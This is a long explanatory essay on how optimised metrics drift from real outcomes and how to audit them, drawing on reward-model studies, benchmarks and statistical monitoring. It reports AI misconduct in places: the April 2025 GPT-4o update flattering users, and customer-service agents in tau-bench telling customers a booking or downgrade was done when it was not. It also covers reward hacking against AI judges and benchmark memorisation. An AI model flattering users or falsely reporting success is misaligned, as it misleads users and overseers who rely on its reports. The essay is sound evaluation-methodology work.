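In the benign case the first view is right. If the goal and the error have variances a and b, as before, and covariance c, the goal averages about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) among cases that score above a high threshold m. This average grows with m whenever a + c is positive, which is the condition for the metric and goal to be positively correlated. A company that had confirmed the correlation before launch could then optimise the metric as hard as it liked and still make progress on the goal.

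In the weak case, optimising the metric harder eventually achieves nothing. The highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors unrelated to the goal, so performance on the goal falls back towards its average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case is worse because bad results are the most likely to get hugely inflated scores. In their example, the goal averages 1 before optimisation, and the chance of an error larger than x falls as a power of x. If that power is two and the smallest error is 1, the goal averages about one ten-thousandth among cases that score above 100. If the power is three, the average is about one millionth, even though huge errors are rarer. The result therefore depends on how the error is connected to the goal, as well as on how common huge errors are.

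The falling gold scores in 2022 rule out the benign case for those reward models, at least over the range tested. Nobody has measured the tails of most other metrics, and ordinary validation is poorly suited to measuring them. A company that checks 1,000 random answers has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing an error that affects one answer in 10,000. Best-of-60,000 sampling would produce about six such errors for every question, and would select one of them if the error inflated the score enough.

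### More accurate judges that trained worse models

If validation were enough, the reward model that did best in validation should usually produce the best results in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold model, trained on pairs of Reddit stories, correctly predicted which story had won more votes in 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller AI judges to reproduce the gold model's choices. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

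The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, so a developer following the first view would have chosen them. But when both kinds of judge were used to train language models to write stories, the immediate judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold model. Their average advantage was 126 points on Elo, a rating system from chess, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons. The advantage was clearly larger than sampling error in five of the eight.

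The same reversal occurred during the training of a single reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer. As with the heart drugs in CAST, how well a measure predicted outcomes in existing cases was a poor guide to what would happen after an intervention.

Validation had some value, because judges trained on the gold model's choices produced much better peak results than untrained ones. The result may also depend on the gold model, which gave immediate verdicts itself and may have favoured stories from judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the immediate judges' stories in only 42. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selecting a reward model by its accuracy before optimisation can lead to the wrong choice for a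 particular gold standard, but it is little evidence of which stories people would prefer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training.

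Before launch, the model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the positive results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

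The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first public statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

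OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the update trained the model on a signal that OpenAI also used to judge whether the model had improved. A more flattering model could score well on both the reward and the A/B tests without being more helpful. The expert testers' judgements were not tied to the reward in this way, but their doubts were hard to quantify and easy to overrule.

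This episode can be used to support both views. A sycophancy test before launch might have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it was adding one, but it hadn't thought such a test necessary until real use revealed the problem. The case is also limited as evidence, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for users' ratings before and after the update. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a confirmed share. The thumbs signal may not be the only cause, since several changes went out together. OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

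Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most of these changes improve checks before launch, and none commits OpenAI to repeatedly measuring users' long-term outcomes after launch.

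### A new test to check an old one

GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test of language models' reasoning. Once the problems were public, models could learn the answers from their training data. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from AI (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

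The comparison depends on the new problems being no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two older models that couldn't have learned from GSM8k also each scored about the same on both tests, which partly makes up for the lack of a baseline wave.

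Other models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact wording of the GSM8k questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation. There were exceptions, so developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen whichever model version scored best on GSM8k.

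The most advanced models of the time scored about the same on GSM8k and GSM1k. Even the models that scored much lower on GSM1k could solve many of its new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of them. GSM8k had therefore become a worse way to compare developers, but most of the progress it showed in the leading models was real. The GSM1k results confirmed only that those models could solve new problems of the same type, because the test was not designed to measure how well they reasoned about anything else.

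### When metric and outcome keep moving together

Some experiments with much stronger optimisation pressure have also found no decline. Raychev and colleagues used an immediate judge and varied how tightly training held a language model to its starting point. The loosest of five settings gave the best result, with a peak gold rating of 1,122, compared with 357 under the tightest. The judge's rating of the stories rose too, so a developer who had limited optimisation as a precaution would have missed a real improvement.

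That experiment lasted only 260 steps, and Yang and colleagues' medical model also improved for its first 240. If they had stopped there, their metric would have looked safe. The number of steps before the peak can also vary widely. When Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges, their largest language model peaked around step 130, the next largest around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that model size had little effect on where the gold score peaked, but they measured distance from the starting model instead of training steps.

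An outcome can also improve on average while part of it gets worse. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of simulated robots, the success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. The simulator recorded both independently of the reward, so a mistaken judge can't explain the result. An audit that counted only successes would have missed the increase in that failure.

### What would settle the question

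The two views differ on what people can learn before optimisation begins. To test this, researchers could take several dozen metrics from different fields, validate each one by the best available method, and publish forecasts of which would fail and at what level of optimisation. They could then randomly assign versions of each system to light, moderate or heavy optimisation. People who didn't know which version they were assessing would measure the real outcome at the start and at regular intervals.

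If the forecasts were mostly right, organisations could validate a metric, set a limit on optimisation and do without regular audits. If validated metrics often failed unexpectedly, organisations would need to keep measuring the outcome. The optimisation would have to continue well beyond the usual stopping point, or metrics that fail late would count as successes.

A cheaper test would measure the tails directly, as Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend for real applications. A developer could generate 100,000 answers, rank them by the target metric, and ask people to judge the top hundred and a random hundred. If the top answers were much better than the random ones, the metric would still be useful at that level of selection. If they were no better, the developer would know that selecting the top tenth of a percent was already too much. The developer would have to repeat the test after each round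 of training, because training changes which answers the model gives.

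## What counts as an independent measure?

Several of the experiments on optimised AI systems used a second AI model to measure the outcome, and that model may have shared some of the metric's errors. Other audit measures have weaknesses too. For example, experts can review only a few cases, and a survey's results depend on who answers. An organisation can compare possible measures by applying four tests to each.

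### Four tests for an audit measure

The audit measure should capture the outcome more directly than the target metric does. In the invented support company, asking customers whether their printer works is a more direct measure of solved problems than counting closed tickets. If the audit measure is no more direct, a gap shows only that two poor measures give different results.

Its errors should also be separate from the metric's. Suppose both numbers contain the same error s, as well as errors of their own:

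target metric = outcome + s + d

audit measure = outcome + s + e

Subtracting the audit measure from the metric cancels any error they share, so the gap between them doesn't show it. For example, a metric might rise by 8 points, of which 1 is real improvement, 4 come from the shared error and 3 come from error specific to the metric. The audit measure would then rise by 5 points, which would appear to confirm five eighths of the gain when only one eighth is real.

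Nobody should gain from raising the score on the audit measure. A developer who picks whichever model version scores best on it is optimising it, much as repeated use of a hidden test leaks information about its contents. The auditor also needs to have no stake in the result, which is difficult when the audited firm pays for the audit.

The audit measure should also cover the cases that matter, including rare and awkward ones. For example, a survey of people who still use a service can't show why others left.

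These tests often conflict. Measures close to the outcome tend to be slow and expensive, so they cover fewer cases. The people who understand the work best, such as a pupil's own teacher, are often the ones whose pay or reputation depends on the result. And managers will be tempted to attach a bonus to any measure that passes all four tests.

A small sample is usually the easiest weakness to accept, because the auditor can calculate and report the sampling error. Shared errors and rewards are worse, because they can make the two measures agree when both are wrong.

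### Three measures for the support assistant

The support company could count reopened tickets for longer, have an AI model judge the conversations, or interview customers.

| Audit measure | Closeness to a solved problem | Errors shared with the closure rate | Who gains from raising it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets still closed after 14 days | Barely closer | Many, because both count silence as success | The support team, which controls how easy reopening is | Every ticket |
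| AI judge | Closer, but it sees nothing after the conversation ends | Some, if it trusts a confident reply | Nobody, unless developers train or select versions with it | Every conversation |
| Interviews after 14 days | Closest | Few | Nobody, if the support team doesn't run them | A sample of customers who agree to talk |

Reopened tickets are the cheapest measure and the worst. Suppose again that every solved problem belongs to a closed ticket. Out of 1,000 requests, 80 were closed but unsolved before tuning, and 150 afterwards. If a fifth of those customers reopen their tickets between the second and fourteenth day, the share still closed after 14 days rises from 76.4% to 83.0%. The company would conclude that 6.6 points of its 8-point gain were real, but the interviews support only one.

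Interviews can miss annoyed customers, who may refuse to talk. If 60% of customers with solved problems answer but only 40% of those with unsolved problems do, the measured success rate before tuning is 78%, while the true rate is 70%. The measured change over six months is still about right as long as those response rates hold. But if the response rate among customers with unsolved problems fell to 30%, the interviews would show a gain of about 5 points instead of 1. The company should therefore also track who declines.

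### AI judges that pass failed work

An AI judge can read every conversation cheaply, but it may accept an assistant's false claim of success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, call this over-crediting. They measured it on τ-bench, a simulation of retail and airline customer service in which a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. The AI judge saw the conversation and the results of the assistant's actions, but not the result of the program's check.

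Of 62 test conversations, 52 had failed, and a judge with general instructions passed nine of those 52. In one, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the assistant told the customer that the flight was booked. In another, the assistant explained how much a customer would save by downgrading but never made the change.

Quinn and colleagues then tried to improve the judge's instructions. They showed an AI model the cases the judge had got wrong, along with the true results, and asked it to rewrite the criteria. They kept the version whose judgements best matched the true results on a separate set of cases. The new criteria included checking that the assistant had really carried out the request.

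With the new criteria, the judge passed six of the 52 failed conversations, down from nine. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as about half as many. On a simulated shopping task, the number fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The judge was also bad at recognising success. With either set of criteria, it passed only two of the ten successful conversations. To see why this matters for an audit, let p be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge passes, and f the share of failures that it passes:

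judged success rate = t p + f (1 − p)

If t and f stay constant, the judged rate changes by (t − f) times the real improvement. With the general instructions, t was 0.20 and f was 0.17, so a real gain of 10 points would have raised the judged rate by about 0.3 points. With the new criteria, the same gain would have raised it by about 0.8 points. Ten successes are too few to estimate t well, but neither version looks usable as an audit measure.

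A more accurate judge could still mislead the company if optimisation changes the share of unsolved problems that the judge passes. Suppose a judge passes 90% of solved problems and 20% of unsolved ones. When the true success rate rises from 70% to 71%, the judged rate rises by 0.7 points. But if tuning also makes the assistant sound more confident, and the judge now passes 40% of unsolved problems, the judged rate rises by 6.5 points.

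Quinn and colleagues think fluent, confident agents cause most over-crediting, but their evidence is thin. On the airline tasks, the judge with general instructions passed three of eight failures by the more elaborate agent and four of eight by the plainer one. They also used the same small model as both agent and judge, so the two could easily have shared errors. A stronger judge from another developer would probably do better, though the paper didn't test one.

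The support company could combine a judge with interviews. It would interview a random sample of customers to estimate t and f, then use them to correct the judge's results for all conversations:

p = (judged success rate − f) / (t − f)

The correction would need new estimates of t and f in every wave, because tuning can change both. It also becomes very unstable when t and f are close, as they were in Quinn and colleagues' experiment.

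### Maintainers who reviewed AI-written code

Human experts have checked the automatic grader for SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited coding test. The test contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). An AI model edits a project's code to fix each problem, and the grader runs unit tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's standards and leaves other features intact.

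In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers thought the reviews were good, so they gained nothing by accepting or rejecting a change.

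For its main analysis, METR asked the maintainers to review only changes that had passed the grader, and counted the rest as rejected. This could have been unfair if the grader often failed good work. In a small check of 27 problems, the maintainers found only one where the grader had rejected a valid change.

The maintainers might also have been stricter than usual. To check, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose the grader passes 60% of a model's changes and the maintainers accept 24%. The correction raises the acceptance rate to about 35% and narrows the gap from 36 points to about 25.

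Across the five models, the corrected gap averaged 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points without the correction. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Many of these had poor code quality, but some broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

The correction is fairly uncertain. With only 47 human-written changes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the corrected acceptance rate could be anything from 30% to 44%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the merged changes and accepted them more readily, in which case 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing a change if a maintainer thought it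 was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, and the models' corrected scores were still roughly half the grader's.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore shows that a SWE-bench score is a poor estimate of how much code maintainers would accept, but not whether the score has become less reliable over time.

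METR doesn't claim that AI models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks. They also ignored the requirement to include new tests, which favoured the AI models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that newer models may do better, and that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks rapid progress could soon close even large gaps.

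### Checking the test for faulty items

A test can also give misleading scores because some of its questions are flawed. An item check shows whether each question and its marking are fair, but unlike an outcome audit, it can't show whether better scores mean better results outside the test.

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which checked for faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 as broken.

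The faults affect scores in different ways. Some tests rejected correct work because it didn't match details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

The best model's score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Tests that checked too little can't easily explain all of these, since the engineers named that as the most common fault in only about 69 tasks. The model may have guessed some of the missing requirements or remembered them from its training data.

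OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken may be low, because nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same detail. Careful vetting beforehand doesn't always prevent these problems. Three reviewers checked every item in SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Repairing every broken task would still not show whether maintainers want the code, because they could reject a messy solution that passes a fair test. Removing bad tasks halfway through an audit can also change the score even if the model stays the same, so an auditor would have to rescore the earlier models on the repaired test before comparing earlier and later results.

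### Why people misjudge their own speed

An employer could ask people whether the AI tools they use help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how accurate the answers would be. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

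The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the trial they thought the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would take an hour without AI, this means the developers thought they had taken 48 minutes when they had taken about 71.

Developers also reported the measured times themselves, by logging how long they spent on each task. They could do this reasonably well, but to estimate the effect of AI they also had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. Random assignment supplied that comparison. The customer interviews avoid this difficulty because customers only have to say whether a problem is solved now, not how much the assistant has improved.

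The slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools. METR (2026) published results in February from a second trial, which began in August 2025. For ten of the original developers, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

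METR considers these estimates unreliable because the trial no longer covered important developers and tasks. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay probably discouraged some people too, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to log their time. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. A randomised trial can fail as an audit measure when participants choose what goes into it.

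METR returned to self-report in a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but when METR (2026) asked about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

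Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may also have been unusual.

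METR still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains. Asking someone else would help with the problem of employees judging their own work, but a manager who had argued for buying the tools would have a stake in the answer.

### How far downstream to measure

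Measures taken later in the process, from writing code to getting people to use it, are closer to the final outcome but are also affected by more outside influences. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

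| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that judged its AI tools by lines of code would report a seventeenfold gain, and one that counted releases would report a 30% gain. The researchers also studied four app marketplaces, measuring use by downloads or number of ratings. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any marketplace.

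These differences don't prove that the extra code was worthless. Demirer and colleagues attribute them mainly to human work that AI hadn't replaced, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally at some stage, with code x and human effort h both starting at one, the stage produces:

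output = (½ x⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If x rises to 2.8 and h stays at one, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The study can't show whether use of the new apps is low because the apps are poor, because people haven't found them yet, or for some other reason. An auditor who looked only at downloads could therefore blame the coding tool for a failure of marketing. Counting only commits would not reveal how much of the code is never released.

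The right point to measure depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to pay developers for commits should look at releases and whether they work, because developers have a lot of influence over both. An investor who expects AI to increase sales needs to know about use. Measuring at several points takes more work, but it shows where the gain disappears.

The study has other limits. The developers in it chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just before a busy period, although the researchers found no sign of different trends beforehand. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for themselves, and has only indirect evidence of quality.

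### Health-care costs and illness

A quantity can be measured accurately and still be a poor proxy for the outcome of interest. For example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared its risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

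Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm treated lower spending as lower need. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would not have revealed its racial bias because, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Measuring illness would not have revealed the bias either if the researchers had looked only at the average over all patients. They had to compare illness between groups, so an audit measure's coverage of different groups matters as well as its closeness to the intended outcome.

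Measures of illness can have some of the same errors as costs. For instance, a count of diagnosed conditions leaves out illnesses in people who have never seen a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, such a count would understate the bias.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

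This repair was sensible, but it made the count of chronic conditions part of the target metric. An auditor who used that count to check the new algorithm would be testing it partly against its own target. Blood-pressure readings or other direct measurements of health would be better, if they also covered patients who rarely see a doctor.

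## How wide must the gap be before anyone acts?

Interviewers reach only a sample of customers, so even a good audit measure gives slightly different results each time. The gap between it and the optimised metric will therefore sometimes widen by chance. An organisation has to decide how much widening to tolerate, and it can set that limit in three ways.

A noise threshold is the largest increase in the gap that chance could plausibly produce. A decision threshold is the increase at which the organisation would change what it does. A floor on the confirmed share is the share of the metric's gain that the audit measure must confirm for the organisation to keep trusting the metric.

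Suppose the new version of the support assistant costs more to run, so the company would keep it only if it solves at least 5 more problems in every hundred. Closures rose by 8 points, so the company would drop the new version if the gap between closures and solved problems widened by more than 3 points. Suppose the company also sets a floor of one half. The table shows the result with 400 interviews in each wave.

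| Threshold | Limit | Measured | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Widening above 6.4 points | 7 points | 0.6 to 13.4 points |
| Decision | Real gain below 5 points | 1 point | −5.4 to 7.4 points |
| Floor | Confirmed share below one half | One eighth | −0.7 to 0.9 |

A gap can cross one threshold without crossing another. With 40,000 interviews per wave, the company could detect a one-point widening, but seven eighths of the gain would be real and no decision would change. If closures had risen by 20 points and solved problems by 8, the confirmed share would be 40%. The company should then keep the new version but stop using closures to choose between versions.

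A floor also needs a minimum change in the metric, because the confirmed share is erratic when the metric has hardly moved.

### What 400 interviews can detect

About 70% of problems are solved in each wave, so the standard error of the change between two waves of 400 interviews is:

√(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 3.2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, in each direction. The ticket log covers every ticket, so it adds no sampling error, and the estimate of how much the gap widened has the same margin. The company can barely conclude that the gap widened, and it can't tell whether the new version is worth keeping.

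It was also fairly lucky to get even that far. If the true widening is 7 points, two waves of 400 interviews have only a 58% chance of showing a statistically significant change. For a true widening of 5 points, the chance is 34%. To have an 80% chance of detecting 5 points at the 5% significance level, the company needs this many interviews per wave:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 1,320

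The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the widening to 2.5 points would quadruple the number to about 5,300.

With 1,320 interviews in each wave and the same results, the real gain would lie between −2.5 and 4.5 points. This rules out the 5 points the company needs, so it should withdraw the new version. The company still couldn't quite conclude that the confirmed share is below one half, because that would require ruling out a gain of 4 points.

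A company that compared the measured share with the floor and ignored the uncertainty would often be wrong. With 400 interviews per wave, a metric whose whole 8-point gain was real would fall below the floor about 10% of the time. A metric with a true share of one eighth would pass about 18% of the time.

### Fixed limits or judgement

Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has used a fixed limit to decide when deaths at English hospitals should trigger an alert. The team monitors 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. It compares deaths in each group with the number expected from patients' ages, illnesses and other risks. The limit is set so that each group at each trust has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil,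 Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers chose a strict limit because people would lose confidence in the system if false alarms were frequent. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a manager to explain away an unwelcome result.

*Want to Confirm State Test Scores?* (Olson, 2002) reports that a committee of the board that governs NAEP, the federal test that researchers compare with state tests, wanted officials to use "informed judgment" and a "reasonable person" standard instead of strict validation. State and NAEP results could diverge simply because the tests may differ in content, format, sampling and how hard pupils try. In one state the committee studied, black fourth-graders' reading gains on NAEP were mostly at the lower score levels. These gains did not show up in the percentage reaching NAEP's "basic" level, so a fixed rule based on that percentage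 would have missed real progress.

The committee also wanted to give states the benefit of the doubt, and proposed that any growth on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test. This is also a fixed limit, and a very lenient one. Under it, the support company could claim that a one-point gain in solved problems confirmed its eight-point gain in closures.

Fixed limits seem better for deciding when to investigate a gap, because nobody can move them after seeing the result. What the gap means is better left to judgement, since nobody can set a limit that allows for every change in who takes a test or answers an interviewer.

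### How repeated looks multiply false alarms

The 5% significance level applies to a single comparison. If the company compares a new wave of interviews with a well-measured baseline every month, and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Checking many groups also increases the number of false alarms. The Imperial team monitors about 16,500 combinations of trust and patient group. At a yearly false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would produce more than 800 alarms a year. At 0.1%, it produces up to 17. Cecil and colleagues estimate that even with this strict limit, chance could account for up to 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) between January 2011 and November 2013.

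### The cumulative-sum rule

The company could reduce false alarms by demanding a larger widening each month, but it would then miss slow, steady drift. A cumulative-sum rule, which is the kind the Imperial team uses, adds up evidence from successive months. A simple version is:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the month's widening since the baseline wave, in standard errors. The rule subtracts the slack, k, each month so that small fluctuations don't build up. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a guide to statistical software, gives 0.5 as the typical value of k. With that value, the rule is best at detecting a shift of one standard error.

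Suppose the company interviews 400 customers a month and knows the baseline gap of 8 points exactly. The standard error of each month's gap is 2.3 points. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a possible run is:

| Month | Gap (points) | Widening (points) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 1.74 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 1.30 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 1.74 | 4.09: alarm |
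| 6 | 15 | 7 | 3.04 | 6.63 |

A separate test each month would detect nothing until month six, because the gap would need to widen by 4.5 points. The cumulative sum passes its limit in month five because four moderately bad months in a row are unlikely to be chance.

The choice of h depends on how the company weighs delay against false alarms. One of the three main methods that SAS, another software company, lists for setting k and h uses the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average run is about 335 months without a shift and eight months after a shift of one standard error. Raising h to 5 increases these figures to about 930 months and ten months, and would have delayed the alarm in the table until month six. With h = 4, a company auditing 50 products this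 way would get a false alarm about every seven months, even though each product would produce one only about every 28 years.

The rule depends heavily on an accurate baseline. If the company had used only 400 interviews for the baseline and measured the gap one standard error too low, every later month would look 2.3 points worse than it was. The alarm would then go off after about eight months on average, even if nothing had changed. With 4,000 baseline interviews, one standard error would be only 0.7 points, but a baseline that much too low would still cause false alarms about every five years instead of every 28. Making the baseline wave much larger than the later ones is therefore worthwhile.

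### Confidence sequences

Besides an alarm, a company may want an estimate it can check at any time. It can't safely use ordinary confidence intervals for this, because they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst therefore can't keep recalculating an interval and draw conclusions whenever the result looks interesting.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that avoids this problem. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it by a stronger condition, which for 95% confidence is:

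P(every interval in the series contains the true value) ≥ 0.95

With a confidence sequence, the company can check the results after every interview and stop for any reason, and the chance that any of its intervals is wrong is still at most 5%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) provides sequences that meet this limit at every sample size. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides versions for large samples that require weaker assumptions about the data.

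In return, the company must accept wider intervals. After 400 interviews, an ordinary interval for the share of solved problems extends 4.5 points either way, while a common large-sample confidence sequence, tuned for about that many interviews, extends 7.0 points. After 1,600 interviews, the ordinary interval extends 2.2 points and the confidence sequence 3.6.

A sequence based on the average of all interviews so far is also slow to show a late change. If solved problems start to fall after a good year, the average falls much less because it still includes the old interviews. The cumulative sum reacts faster because it never drops below zero, however good the earlier months were. But it will give a false alarm if the company uses it for long enough, so the two methods work well together.

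### How noisy the school comparison is

Ho and his co-authors have carefully accounted for noise in the gap between state tests and NAEP. In the August 2026 version of their paper, reardon and colleagues compare two-year changes from 2009 to 2024 in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. They leave out the change from 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. They could estimate only about half of the possible state trends, partly because states often change their tests.

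For each state and each test, their model has three parts:

observed change = average change + the state's true difference from the average + error

A state's true differences on the two tests can be correlated, but the model assumes that the errors are independent. The reliability of a test's changes is the share of their variance that is real:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

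Since 2015, NAEP's estimates of states' two-year score changes have had a reliability of 0.45. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so sampling error is large compared with the changes that happen in two years. In standard deviations of pupils' scores, states' true changes have a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the typical error in NAEP's estimate of one state's change is 0.047.

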